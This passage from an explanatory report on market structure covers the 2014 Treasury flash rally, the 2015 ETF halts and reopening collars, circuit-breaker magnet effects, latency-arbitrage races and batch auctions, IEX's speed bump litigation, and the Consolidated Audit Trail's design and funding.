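Investigators checked the usual explanations. Weak retail sales figures had come out at 8:30, but a surprise of that size would normally lower the yield by about 2 basis points. It fell by 11 in the next 25 minutes, perhaps because many investors had bet on higher interest rates and were abandoning those bets. That does not explain why the yield fell again and recovered an hour later. Two large orders to buy futures, for bonds with a face value of $300 million and $210 million, arrived near the start of that swing, but orders of that size were common on other days. There were few stop orders, and they traded close to their trigger prices.

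A burst of cancellations also slowed CME's matching engine, with messages peaking at about 40 per millisecond. The cancelled orders were too far from the market price to have moved it directly. But some programs monitor latency and change their behaviour when it jumps, so the burst could have affected the price indirectly in a way that does not appear in the records. The recovery began as several large sell orders in 30-year bond futures came within the ten price levels that traders can see, though this may also have been a coincidence.

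The cause could also have been outside the data, which left out trading between banks and their customers, as well as options and interest-rate swaps. The U.S. Department of the Treasury and the other agencies acknowledged that any one regulator often had only a partial view. Even so, they knew far more about who had traded than the SEC had known in early 2010. Their main difficulty was understanding, the second test of practical oversight. Account records can show that a program bought as the price rose, but not what would have happened if it had stopped.

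CME had circuit breakers for Treasury futures, but the platforms for trading the bonds had none. Prices in the two markets followed each other within about 5 milliseconds, so a halt in futures alone would have left bond traders without a price they relied on. That December, CME added limits on price moves in some interest-rate futures.

### Firms that traded with themselves

Investigators noticed that some firms were on both sides of the same trade. This "self-trading" can happen by accident when a firm runs several programs at once. One program places a sell order, another places a buy order, and the matching engine pairs them. The firm's position doesn't change, but the trade still counts as volume.

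| Self-trading in the ten-year bond | Bonds | Futures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and volatile comparison days | 5.6% | 2.7% |
| October 15, while prices rose | 14.9% | 11.5% |
| October 15, while prices fell back | 1.2% | 4.8% |

Nearly all of the self-trading came from principal trading firms. In the bonds, self-trades started by a buy order exceeded those started by a sell order by about $160 million while prices rose, close to a fifth of the market's net aggressive buying. A program that treated this as a sign of real demand would have been misled. The agencies did not establish whether self-trading contributed to the price swing or decide whether any of it was illegal, which can depend on whether the firm intended to deceive others.

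Exchanges offer a setting that blocks such trades, but some exchanges made it optional. A supervisor at one of these firms could therefore have used this simple safeguard if the firm knew its programs were trading with each other.

### August 24, 2015: shares open late and funds fall too far

The stock market's new safeguards faced their first severe test on a Monday morning after heavy selling in Asia. SEC staff described that morning in a research note, whose summary appears in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The S&P 500 fund SPY opened 5.2% below Friday's close. It was down 7.8% by 9:35 and was back above its opening price by 9:40.

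Many other exchange-traded funds did worse. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016), 19% of them fell by 20% or more. The price bands set off 1,278 halts that day, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, a category that consists mostly of such funds. The affected products averaged more than three halts each, while the other 80% of products had none.

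A market maker prices a fund's shares by valuing what the fund holds. If a fund holds 100 companies and only 40 are trading, the market maker has to guess the value of the other 60 and will bid low to be safe. That morning, much of the guessing was about shares that had not opened, rather than shares the price bands had halted. The NYSE still used people in its opening process, especially on volatile days, and they took time to find a sensible price. It had opened only 38% of its companies in the S&P 500 by 9:35, and 86% by 9:45. Other venues were already trading the same shares, as in 2010, when orders had bypassed the NYSE's slow mode. The E-mini had also been paused from 9:25 to 9:30, after falling by its 5% limit.

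Late openings cannot fully explain the falls in fund prices. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reports that a fund following the Nasdaq-100 index also fell much further than its shares, even though Nasdaq opened all of those shares on time. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, a paper by Gerig and Murphy on the SEC's website, attributes the halts in funds to a simultaneous jump in trading and withdrawal of orders. The SEC's figures fit this account. In the first minutes, trading in funds was more than 400% above normal in most size groups, while the quantity of orders near the best price was down by more than 90%.

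The late openings also kept the market-wide halt from triggering. That halt depends on the official S&P 500 index, which used prices from each company's main exchange, so a stock that had not yet opened on the NYSE still counted at Friday's price. The official index therefore fell by only 5.2%, short of the 7% threshold, although shares in SPY were down 8% on live prices. Trading continued because the software correctly applied the rule to old prices.

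### How the reopening rules prolonged the disorder

Most of the affected funds were listed on NYSE Arca, which reopened halted funds by auction. To prevent absurd prices, the exchange limited how far the auction price could be from the last trade. For a fund priced above $50, this "collar" was only 1%.

Suppose a fund is worth $95 but last traded at $70. The auction can raise the price by only 1%, to $70.70, so many buyers get no shares and push the price up as soon as trading resumes. If the price band is 10% wide, it stops the rise at $77.77, and the fund pauses for another five minutes. The next auction can again add only 1%, and the next band stops the price at about $86.40. After one more pause, the fund can finally reach $95. The auction limit and the price band, both meant to prevent wild prices, have together kept the price too low for at least ten extra minutes.

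SEC staff found a similar pattern. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that Arca's auctions produced less scattered prices than those of other exchanges but left many orders unfilled. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump*, noted that 60% of the halts came while prices were recovering from their lows.

ICI, the fund industry's trade body, also complained that the exchanges were poorly coordinated. Its *Traders, Start Your Engines* explains that after a halt some exchanges returned orders to brokers while others kept them, and that some halts came within a minute of a reopening. ICI had an interest in blaming the exchanges rather than the funds, but the exchanges soon accepted much of the criticism.

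People had little chance to help. Paul Schatz, who managed money for clients, saw funds down 40% and tried to buy, but prices bounced back before he could type the orders. Another adviser, Theodore Feight, had stop orders meant to limit losses to 15%, but they sold at losses of 30%.

### What the exchanges changed

In December 2015, NYSE Arca called its collars "too narrow" in a filing published as the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2015). It proposed wider ones for the time being:

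| Last price of the fund | Collar on August 24 | Proposed collar |
|---|---|---|
| $25 or less | 5% | 10% |
| More than $25, up to $50 | 2% | 5% |
| More than $50 | 1% | 3% |

The exchanges then agreed on a common method, which Arca set out in the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2016). If trading in a share pauses at the bottom of its band, at $23.75, the auction after five minutes can set a price as low as $22.56, 5% below the band. If sellers still outnumber buyers, the exchange waits five more minutes and lowers the limit to $21.37, and so on. The upper limit stays at the top of the old band, leaving room for a rebound. The length of the halt now depends on both the clock and whether enough orders have arrived.

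Other venues must now wait for this auction. Previously, they could restart without it after ten minutes, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twelfth Amendment* (2016). The Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017) keeps one exception. If the main exchange's own systems have failed, other venues can restart without the auction, but only once new price bands are in place.

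The NYSE also stopped accepting stop orders and promised to provide more information before shares open, according to its *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*. The SEC later charged the NYSE and two affiliates, including Arca, over several failures. According to FTF News, these included the use of price collars during unusual volatility.

### China's breaker and the magnet effect

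China introduced a circuit breaker for its whole stock market on January 4, 2016. If the CSI 300 index of large companies rose or fell by 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and if the move reached 7%, trading stopped for the rest of the day. The index hit both thresholds on the first day, after weak manufacturing figures set off selling, as The TRADE reported. On January 7 the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening. When trading resumed after the pause, the fall reached 7% in a minute or two, and the market closed before 10 a.m. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

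Many people blamed the "magnet effect", in which traders hurry to sell before a halt and so bring it about. If the index is down 6.5% and trading stops for the day at 7%, an investor who planned to sell later that afternoon is safer selling immediately, even at a poor price. If enough investors do this, the fall reaches 7% without any new information. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modeled this logic in a 1994 paper, *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*.

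China's design gave traders a strong reason to sell quickly, because its thresholds were close together and the second one closed the market. The speed of the fall on January 7 fits the theory. But frightened investors might have sold just as fast without a breaker, and shares fell by about 5% on January 11, after the breaker was suspended. Two days of halts are too little evidence to distinguish between the two explanations.

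Limits on single shares provide many more cases. Cho, Russell and colleagues, in *The magnet effect of price limits* (2003), studied five-minute price changes on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where a share could move no more than 7% in a day. Prices rose faster as they neared the upper limit, but there was only weak evidence that they fell faster near the lower one. That supports a magnet effect among buyers more than among sellers. Abad and Pascual, in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2007), studied the Spanish exchange, where a share that reaches its limit goes into a short auction, and found that traders did not rush to trade before the auction. The results may differ because a Taiwanese limit could shut traders out for the day, while a Spanish one delayed them by minutes. But the two markets differed in other ways, and neither study covered a market-wide halt.

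### March 2020

As the coronavirus spread in March 2020, falling prices triggered market-wide trading halts on American exchanges four times. The previous such halt was in 1997.

| Date | Time of the 7% halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

If the next threshold had acted as a strong magnet, the index's fall should have reached 13% after at least some of these halts. It never did, although it came close on March 16. Traders had less reason to hurry than in China, because the first two American thresholds are 6 points apart rather than 2, and only a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. On March 16 the halt came within seconds of the opening, too soon for traders to rush to sell during the main session, though they had been selling futures overnight.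 This evidence is limited, since it covers only four days in one extraordinary month.

On three of the four days, the index still closed below the level at which the halt had stopped trading. Investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less. Each halt gave them 15 minutes to read the news, check their positions and send new orders, time that Schatz had lacked in 2015. Shares, options and futures also stopped together, so nobody had to price one using another that was closed.

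Halts in single securities are still not coordinated in this way. Under the 2016 reopening method, a fund can resume trading once the buy and sell orders in its own auction balance, even if many of the shares it holds are still halted.

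## 2013 onwards: the speed race is modelled, measured and slowed

Trading halts interrupt a market on its worst days. In July 2013 the economists Cramton, Budish and Shim began circulating an argument that exchanges also had a fault on ordinary days, in the way their matching engines handle time. Their paper *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) traced the competition for speed to engines that can trade at any instant and process messages one at a time. This combination rewards whoever is fastest, even when everyone sees the same news at the same moment.

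### A prize for reacting first

The prices of the E-mini and the SPY move together over a day or a minute. But at 1:51:39.590 p.m. in Chicago on August 9, 2011, the E-mini jumped by about 2.5 index points, and for an instant the SPY did not move. A firm that bought the SPY at the old price and sold the E-mini at the new one made a nearly certain profit. Cramton and colleagues counted about a thousand such opportunities a day in this one pair, worth roughly $75 million a year.

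When the E-mini jumps, market makers in the SPY send messages to cancel their old offers, while other firms send orders to buy at the old price, a practice called latency arbitrage or sniping. Even if all the firms have identical equipment and react at the same time, the engine has to put one message first. Each market maker has one cancellation in the queue against orders from many rivals, so it usually loses.

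Firms therefore spend heavily on being slightly faster. Spread Networks laid a nearly straight cable between Chicago and New York, at an estimated cost of $300 million, to cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. By 2013 microwave links had cut the round trip to 8.5 milliseconds and made the cable obsolete. The typical opportunity in the E-mini and the SPY lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the typical profit hardly changed. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm has to buy speed because its rivals do.

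### Who pays for the race

The economists' model assumes conditions as favourable as possible to market makers. A share's value follows a public signal exactly, nobody has secret information, and a firm can always sell what it holds for its true value. Sniping still keeps the bid-ask spread above zero, even though competition should eliminate it under these conditions.

Suppose five equally fast firms trade a share. One is the market maker and the other four wait to snipe. Ten investors arrive each minute. Each trades one share and pays the market maker h cents, which is half the spread. Once a minute, news moves the share's value by 2 cents. Whoever snipes the old price gains 2 − h cents, because the market maker's price was already h cents away from the old value.

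All five firms react to the news, and each has a one-in-five chance of being first. A sniper therefore earns an average of one-fifth of 2 − h a minute. The market maker earns 10 × h from investors and loses four-fifths of 2 − h to snipers. Firms can switch roles, so the two roles must pay equally well, which means that:

10 × h = 1 × (2 − h)

In general, the rate at which investors arrive times half the spread equals the rate at which the price jumps times the average amount by which a jump exceeds half the spread. Jumps smaller than half the spread count as zero, because nobody gains by sniping them.

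In the example, h is 2 ÷ 11, or about 0.18 cents. American share prices mostly move in whole cents, so a real spread could not be this small, but the logic is the same. The ten investors pay about 1.8 cents a minute between them, which is also what snipers stand to win. Firms keep joining the race and buying faster equipment until they spend as much as they stand to win, so investors end up paying for the equipment.

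The equation has no term for speed, so the spread would stay the same if every firm became a thousand times faster. If prices jumped twice a minute instead of once, h would rise to 0.33 cents.

Sniping also discourages market makers from offering many shares. A market maker that offers two shares loses money on both when a sniper trades first, but perhaps only two investors in ten want to buy two. For the second share, the balance is 2 × h = 2 − h, so half the spread rises to about 0.67 cents. Anyone who wants to trade a large quantity therefore pays more for each extra share.

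### About one race a minute

The E-mini and the SPY are one pair among thousands, and nobody had a good way to estimate the total. Aquilina and colleagues could try because their nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange included failed attempts. They looked for moments when at least two traders acted on the same share at the same price, at least one of them was trying to trade, and at least one succeeded while another failed.

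The messages also had to arrive close enough together that the second trader could not have been responding to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and report the result, and the fastest traders needed at least 29 more to respond. Two messages less than about 179 microseconds apart were therefore probably reactions to the same outside news. The researchers adjusted this window for each race, up to a maximum of 500 microseconds.

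The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The races in one share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for about 22% of the value traded. The first successful message most often beat the first failed one by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the loser's message had reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order.

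A few firms dominated the races:

| Portion of the total | Six most successful firms | All other traders |
|---|---|---|
| Races won | 82% | 18% |
| Shares taken from the book in races | about 80% | about 20% |
| Shares supplied to the book and taken in races | about 42% | about 58% |

The same six firms also made most of the losing attempts, as one would expect if several very fast competitors each won some of the races.

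An average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth of races lost money when the shares were valued one second later. But profits from races came to 0.53 basis points of the value of all trading outside races, or 53 cents on a $10,000 trade. Investors' average trading cost, measured by the spread they actually paid, was just over 3 basis points. Aquilina and colleagues concluded that ending the races would cut the cost of liquidity by 17%. That figure comes from a model that assumes competition would pass the saving on to investors, and no exchange had yet tried ending the races.

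### The missing losers

An exchange's ordinary data feed lists every event that changes the order book but leaves out failed attempts to buy or cancel, which don't change it. A reader would see that a firm had bought 500 shares, but not that three other firms had tried to buy them or that the seller had tried to withdraw the offer. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* compares this to seeing the winner of a race without the losers.

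The exchange's computers had sent each loser a notice that its message was too late, so evidence of the races already existed. As far as Aquilina and colleagues knew, nobody in universities, regulation or the industry had studied such a complete set of messages. The FCA saw the races only after it used section 165 of the Financial Services and Markets Act to demand the messages. Regulators around the world had already investigated high-frequency trading, and some had ruled on plans to slow it down, without this basic measurement. Even with a precise record of every trade, a supervisor can therefore fail the first test of practical oversight, which is to see what the machines do.

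Researchers without such access still have the same problem. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) finds that orders often reach CME's matching engine within microseconds of each other. Races like those in London are the leading explanation, but CME's public feed omits failed attempts, so the study cannot confirm this.

*Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) finds that the gaps between events in the order book cluster at about 29 microseconds, which it attributes to the time a fast firm needs to receive news of one event and get an order back to the exchange. Some orders that arrive in quick succession are therefore reactions to each other rather than rival reactions to the same news, so speed alone does not prove that there was a race.

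Public prices can at least show when sniping was possible. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) counts a sniping opportunity when the midpoint between bid and ask suddenly rises more than a cent above the previous ask, or falls more than a cent below the previous bid. For a share offered at $12.34, the midpoint would have to rise above $12.35. The method needs no confidential data, but it cannot show who raced or how many firms lost.

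The evidence about who gains is better for dark pools, which often copy their prices from public exchanges and can lag slightly behind them. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites research in which high-frequency traders were on the profitable side of 96% to 99% of trades made at out-of-date prices.

### Auctions every tenth of a second

Cramton and colleagues proposed that exchanges replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, held perhaps every tenth of a second. During each interval, traders would send and cancel orders without seeing one another's orders. The exchange would then find the price at which the quantities to buy and sell match, and carry out all the trades at that price.

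Suppose a market maker is offering 100 shares at $12.34, and 30 milliseconds into a 100-millisecond interval, news raises their value to $12.40. The market maker has 70 milliseconds left to cancel, which is plenty for an ordinary trading computer. If it does not cancel, three other firms might bid $12.37, $12.38 and $12.39. The auction price will then be between $12.38 and $12.39, so the market maker loses at most two cents a share instead of six. The firms have to compete on price because arriving first no longer wins the shares.

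Being 5 microseconds faster than everyone else would help only if the news came so close to the deadline that the fastest firm could react and the others could not. That window is 5 microseconds out of 100,000, or one chance in 20,000, so few firms would spend $300 million on a cable to gain the advantage.

The economists expected supervision to improve too. Programs would have a fixed time to process the latest prices, so firms would have less reason to sacrifice reliable code for speed. Regulators would have a clearer record of the order of events. But a tenth of a second is half a person's reaction time, so staff would still have to supervise trading through limits.

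The case for batch auctions is weaker when some investors have private information, which the original model left out. Market makers in the auctions may then be able to charge more than their costs. In theory, exchanges could fix this by letting traders make their orders depend on the imbalance between buyers and sellers.

### A coil of cable and an order that steps back

IEX, which became an American stock exchange in 2016, kept continuous trading but slowed down orders. Judge Walker (2022), in *Citadel Securities LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, explains that every order to IEX passes through a 38-mile coil of cable, which the exchange calls its speed bump. The trip takes about 350 microseconds. Regulation NMS protects only prices that a trader can get immediately, so before IEX could become an exchange, the SEC had to decide that a delay of less than a millisecond was short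 enough to count as immediate.

The coil alone would not change who wins a race, since it delays a market maker's cancellation by as much as a sniper's order. But IEX's own computer receives prices from other exchanges without the delay, and it can use the extra time to change its customers' orders for them. If an IEX customer is bidding $12.32 for a share, the process works like this:

1. Bids of $12.32 begin to disappear from other exchanges.
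2. A fast firm notices and sends IEX an order to sell at $12.32, which enters the coil.
3. IEX's computer receives the same news directly. A formula called the crumbling quote indicator predicts that the best bid is about to fall, and it switches on for two milliseconds.
4. IEX lowers the customer's bid to $12.31.
5. The fast firm's order leaves the coil and finds nobody bidding $12.32.

Customers get this protection on displayed orders by choosing the D-Limit order type, which the SEC approved in 2020. IEX said in its filing that D-Limit was meant to protect traders who supply liquidity from firms that can predict price changes. Before D-Limit, IEX had used the indicator only for certain hidden orders. The formula is public, so other traders can work out when a D-Limit order should move. They could not do that for Hide Not Slide, because the rules EDGA had filed were incomplete.

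Most of the evidence on how well D-Limit works comes from IEX, which has an interest in the result. One common measure compares the price of a trade with the market price shortly afterwards. A buyer who pays $12.32 just before the price falls to $12.31 has lost a cent. IEX reported that D-Limit orders did better on this measure than displayed orders on other exchanges, and that customers who used them well were about as likely to complete their trades. A year after the launch, IEX said that D-Limit trades were less likely to be followed by immediate losses.

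That is how the mechanism should work, but it is weak evidence that the market as a whole gained. Traders chose whether to use D-Limit, and those who did may have differed from other traders in ways that affected the results. IEX also compared the five months before the October 2020 launch with the five months after it, and other market conditions could have changed between the two periods.

### Citadel's two court cases

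Citadel Securities, a market maker and high-frequency trading firm, asked a federal appeals court to overturn the SEC's approval of D-Limit. It argued that the indicator would catch bursts of normal trading as well as latency arbitrage. IEX's data showed that the indicator was on for an average of 0.007% of the day for each stock, or about 1.64 seconds, but 24% of displayed trading on IEX took place in that time. Trading while the indicator was on was therefore about 3,400 times as fast as the day's average.

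Walker thought it very unlikely that ordinary investors would hit those moments by chance. Citadel replied that a large order sent to several exchanges at once can itself move prices and switch the indicator on. Walker accepted the SEC's answer that a broker can send IEX's part of the order slightly early, so that all the parts arrive together.

The figures fit latency arbitrage but measure it less directly than the London messages do. Ordinary trades also cluster when prices move, and other data from IEX showed a smaller contrast. In March 2020 the indicator was on for 0.125% of the day and covered 22% of displayed trading, about 176 times the average rate. In July 2022 the court ruled that the SEC had acted reasonably on substantial evidence, which it could do without deciding which explanation was correct.

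The SEC had rejected a plan from EDGA, by then part of the exchange company Cboe, to impose a four-millisecond delay, all day, on only the traders who take existing offers. Market makers could have used the delay to change any of their prices, and Cboe gave no evidence of latency arbitrage on the exchange. D-Limit follows a fixed formula and applies for only a tiny part of the day, which made its effects easier to check in advance.

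Citadel sued again after the SEC approved a similar system for a new IEX options exchange in September 2025. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a certain date. American exchanges list about 11,000 shares but about 1.5 million options, so a change in one share's price can make thousands of offers out of date. In *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Judge Rosenbaum (2026) cites one options market maker that spent at least $10 million a year just to reduce its losses to faster firms. Another, Volant Trading, said the cost of keeping up had forced it to leave the business.

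Citadel objected that the system is one-sided. IEX cancels or changes a market maker's price when the market is about to move against the market maker, but leaves the price alone when the move would make the trade more profitable. The SEC had acknowledged that some market makers would benefit directly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange*. Rosenbaum accepted the SEC's view that this was fair, because market makers have to keep offering prices on a huge number of options and might offer better prices if they had more protection. The better prices were still a prediction when the court ruled for the SEC in May 2026, since the options exchange had not yet opened.

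The case also showed that a complete record of trading is difficult to use. Citadel wanted the SEC to search its central audit trail, which takes in more than 400 billion records a day, to see how often the system would affect small investors' orders. Rosenbaum ruled that the SEC did not have to build a model for this within the 90 days the law allows for such decisions. The SEC relied instead on comment letters, its own experience and IEX's estimate that the system would affect prices for less than 0.001% of the day on average. For some options the figure was as high as 0.2%, or about 47 seconds.

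### Is the race worth stopping?

Michael Lewis wrote in *Flash Boys* that the market was "rigged", while Bill Harts, a lobbyist for high-frequency traders, called widespread latency arbitrage a "myth". Aquilina and colleagues found some truth in both views. A household saving for retirement has little reason to worry about a cost of half a basis point, but a pension fund that trades $10 billion of shares a year would pay about $530,000. That is small compared with the fund but a significant sum for its members.

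The total is less certain. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that the races were worth about £60 million a year in Britain and, by extension, about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. The global figure ranged from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how they defined a race. Rosenbaum's statement that investors lose "more than $5 billion each year" is more definite than the study supports, though the estimate leaves out futures, currencies, bonds and options.

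Automation saved investors money, and defenders of fast trading can cite this, but most of the savings came before firms were competing over microseconds. Batch auctions would still let algorithms set prices. A ban on fast firms would be a poor remedy, because in the London data the six leading firms took most of the shares traded in races but also supplied about 42% of them. Banning them would remove useful offers along with the sniping.

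Exchanges have a financial incentive to keep the race going. Modern stock exchanges make their money from data and speed rather than trading fees, according to a lecture by Budish summarised in a16z crypto's *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets*. If a few microseconds no longer decided who traded, firms would pay less for colocation and the fastest data, so an exchange that switched to batch auctions would risk its own income to save investors money.

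Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, raised the possibility of batch auctions in June 2014. She asked whether exchanges had enough freedom to try designs that made speed less important, and said the SEC should reconsider its rules if they did not. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2020) reports that all 13 American stock exchanges still used a continuous order book six years later.

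The NYSE and others supported Citadel in the first case against IEX's system, and three options exchanges did so in the second. As IEX's competitors, they had reason to oppose it regardless of what they earned from selling speed. Trading firms were divided. The algorithmic trading firm XTX Markets supported the SEC in the first case, and the options market maker CTC did so in the second. By 2025 IEX had about 3% of American share trading. Its small share may mean many traders see little value in the delay, but brokers also choose exchanges for their rebates and the number of shares on offer.

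## 2012 to 2026: rules for algorithms and a full record of trading

The central audit trail that Citadel wanted the SEC to search began as a response to the flash crash. The SEC proposed it on May 26, 2010, less than three weeks after the crash, and adopted it as Rule 613 in July 2012. The exchanges did not report it complete until July 2024. Meanwhile, European regulators wrote detailed rules for trading algorithms. The CFTC proposed letting its staff read trading firms' source code, then dropped the plan.

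For decades the SEC had gathered trading records by sending brokers questionnaires, called "blue sheets" after the colour of the paper. An electronic version from the late 1980s is still in use. It lists completed trades and the customers they were made for, but leaves out orders, changes and cancellations, so a spoofer who places 50 orders and cancels 49 appears in the blue sheets as having made one trade.

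Two later systems recorded orders, one for shares and one for options, but neither covered the whole market. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), linking their data to other records was slow and prone to error, partly because the records did not always share the details needed to match them.

### How the audit trail follows an order

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) covers American shares and listed options. Exchanges and brokers report to it each event in the handling of an order, from when a broker receives or creates the order to its execution or cancellation. Each report gives the time, the order's terms (such as price and size), and codes for the firm and the customer's account.

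Suppose an investor asks Broker A to buy 1,000 shares at $12.34 or less. Broker A labels the order A-17 and passes it to Broker B, which labels it B-902. Broker B sends 600 shares of the order to one exchange and 400 to another. The first exchange fills all 600, but the second fills only 100 before Broker B cancels the remaining 300.

Both brokers report the handover from A to B, and the central computer identifies A-17 and B-902 as the same order by matching details in the two reports. It does the same at each exchange, then gives the whole chain a single number. An investigator can trace the 300 cancelled shares back to the investor's account, which once meant writing to each firm in turn.

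A missing report or a mistyped label breaks the chain, so the system checks what firms send and asks them to correct it. The SEC sets out the timetable, in Eastern time:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 a.m., first day after the trade | Exchanges and brokers send their reports |
| Noon, first day | The system tells firms about errors |
| 8 a.m., second day | Regulators can use the raw data |
| 8 a.m., third day | Firms send corrections |
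| 8 a.m., sixth day | Regulators can use corrected and linked data |

Knight Capital's faulty program ran for about 45 minutes. On this timetable, regulators would have received the raw data two days later and the full chains of orders six days later. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so even a record that arrived within a minute would have come after a loss of about that size. The SEC's faster tool, MIDAS, collects exchanges' data feeds but cannot follow an order from the customer through each broker. The firm, its broker and the exchange still have to stop a faulty program in time.

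Investigators can wait six days for the audit trail's data. The audit trail would have shortened the five-month inquiry into the flash crash, but it does not cover futures, so staff would still have had to match it with CME's records of E-mini futures trading. Even complete data does not guarantee an explanation, as the inquiry into the Treasury market in October 2014 showed.

The record also lacks spoken offers on exchange floors, which brokers and market makers do not have to report until at least July 2030. Some in the industry had estimated the cost of reporting them by assuming that each floor participant would have to hire a full-time employee to do it. The SEC thought there were cheaper ways and refused to make the exception permanent.

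### Which clock to believe

Firms timestamp their own reports, so the record's accuracy depends partly on how closely their clocks agree. Under the current plan, brokers must keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of official U.S. time, and exchanges must keep theirs within 100 microseconds. Clocks used only for manual orders can be off by up to a second.

Suppose Broker A's clock is 50 milliseconds fast and Broker B's is 50 milliseconds slow. A sends an order at exactly 10:00:00 and stamps it 10:00:00.050. B receives it a millisecond later and stamps it 9:59:59.951, so the record shows the order arriving 99 milliseconds before it was sent.

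In this case, the labels on the order still show the true sequence, but they can't show which of two unrelated brokers acted first. A single exchange can rank messages by its own clock, but comparisons between firms are much less reliable. The winning margin in the London races was typically thousands of times smaller than the brokers' permitted clock error. Since 2018, European rules have required high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of standard time.

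### Customers without names

The original plan would have put customers' names, addresses and social security numbers into the trail. The SEC dropped the social security numbers in 2020, before brokers had to report them. In February 2025 it stopped requiring names, addresses and years of birth for individual Americans. An SEC order in January 2026 ended the collection of all customer details and let the exchanges delete those they already held.

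A broker now converts each social security number into a code, and a separate system converts that code into a customer number. The same person should get the same customer number at every broker, so an investigator can see that accounts at five brokers belong to one person without knowing who it is. The method is less reliable for foreign customers, who may have given different brokers different identity documents and so appear as several people.

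To identify an account's owner, regulators have to ask the broker, usually through the blue sheets. Brokers normally have ten business days to reply. The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, told the SEC that one reply could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted social security numbers. Removing names from the trail therefore protects people if that database is breached, but leaves regulators relying on an older system with its own security problems. In a June letter, SIFMA (2026), the brokers' trade body, urged the SEC to replace the blue sheets for shares and options with a secure central system for such requests.

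Removing names from the trail has not settled the objections to it. Plaintiffs in a Texas class action are challenging the SEC's authority to create it at all, and in February 2026 the court extended a pause in the case until July. In its own April release, the SEC asks what would stop "a bad actor" at the agency or an exchange from monitoring someone out of personal or political hostility. Because the trail lets supervisors see every trader, their use of it also needs oversight.

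### Who decides and who pays

In 2016 the SEC expected the Consolidated Audit Trail to process about 58 billion records a day and cost about $55.8 million a year to run. In 2024 it took in 154 trillion events, about 611 billion per trading day, and its first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. Much of the traffic comes from options, where market makers update their prices whenever the underlying share moves. The number of options quotes on a typical day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion by March 2025.

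The exchanges and FINRA jointly own the trail and vote on decisions about it. Each has one vote, but most exchanges belong to larger groups. FINRA complained that four groups controlled 21 of the 27 votes, which let them impose costs on everyone else. Brokers help pay for the system but can only advise on these decisions.

In 2023 the SEC approved a formula for sharing the audit trail's costs between exchanges and brokers. Citadel and the American Securities Association, which represents regional financial firms, challenged it, and a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025. The court objected that the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their entire share on to brokers, and that it had relied on cost estimates from 2016. The exchanges kept the trail running with money they had collected under the formula before the ruling.

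A new formula followed in March 2026, splitting the bill equally among three groups: the exchanges and FINRA, buyers' brokers, and sellers' brokers. Each group's share of the $156 million budget for 2026 is about $52 million. The exchanges cannot charge their members a new fee to recover their share directly. Brokers' payments end in March 2028. The American Securities Association went back to court within days of the new formula.

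The exchanges reduced the budget partly by getting permission to link orders more slowly, delete options market makers' quotes after six months and delete everything else after three years. The authorities charged Navinder Sarao almost five years after the flash crash, so in a similar case involving shares, the evidence might be gone unless somebody had already saved a copy.

### The SEC proposes to take over

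In its April 2026 concept release, the SEC asked whether it should keep the trail, change it or replace it. FINRA (2026) called a consolidated audit trail essential and traced much of its cost and complexity to design choices in Rule 613. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Comment Letter in Response to the SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail Concept Release* blamed the funding model for cost overruns and legal uncertainty, and recommended paying for the trail out of the SEC's budget. Citadel, which had sued over the previous funding formula, also supported funding from Congress.

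On November 20 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). Under the proposal, the SEC would take ownership of the audit trail and run it with money from Congress, while exchanges and brokers would send it much the same data as before, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the results for at least three years. The 50-millisecond limit for most clocks would remain.

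The proposal would put one organisation in charge of deciding what to collect, paying for it and using it, so it would be clearer whom to blame for a bad decision. It would also make the trail depend on annual votes in Congress, and a tight budget could lead to further deletions. The exchanges would still have to supervise their own markets, and Nasdaq and Cboe want equal access to the data to do so. *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should Be Made to CAT*, a letter Atkins wrote as the agency's chairman, promised market participants a voice before and after the change. They have until January 25, 2027, to comment.

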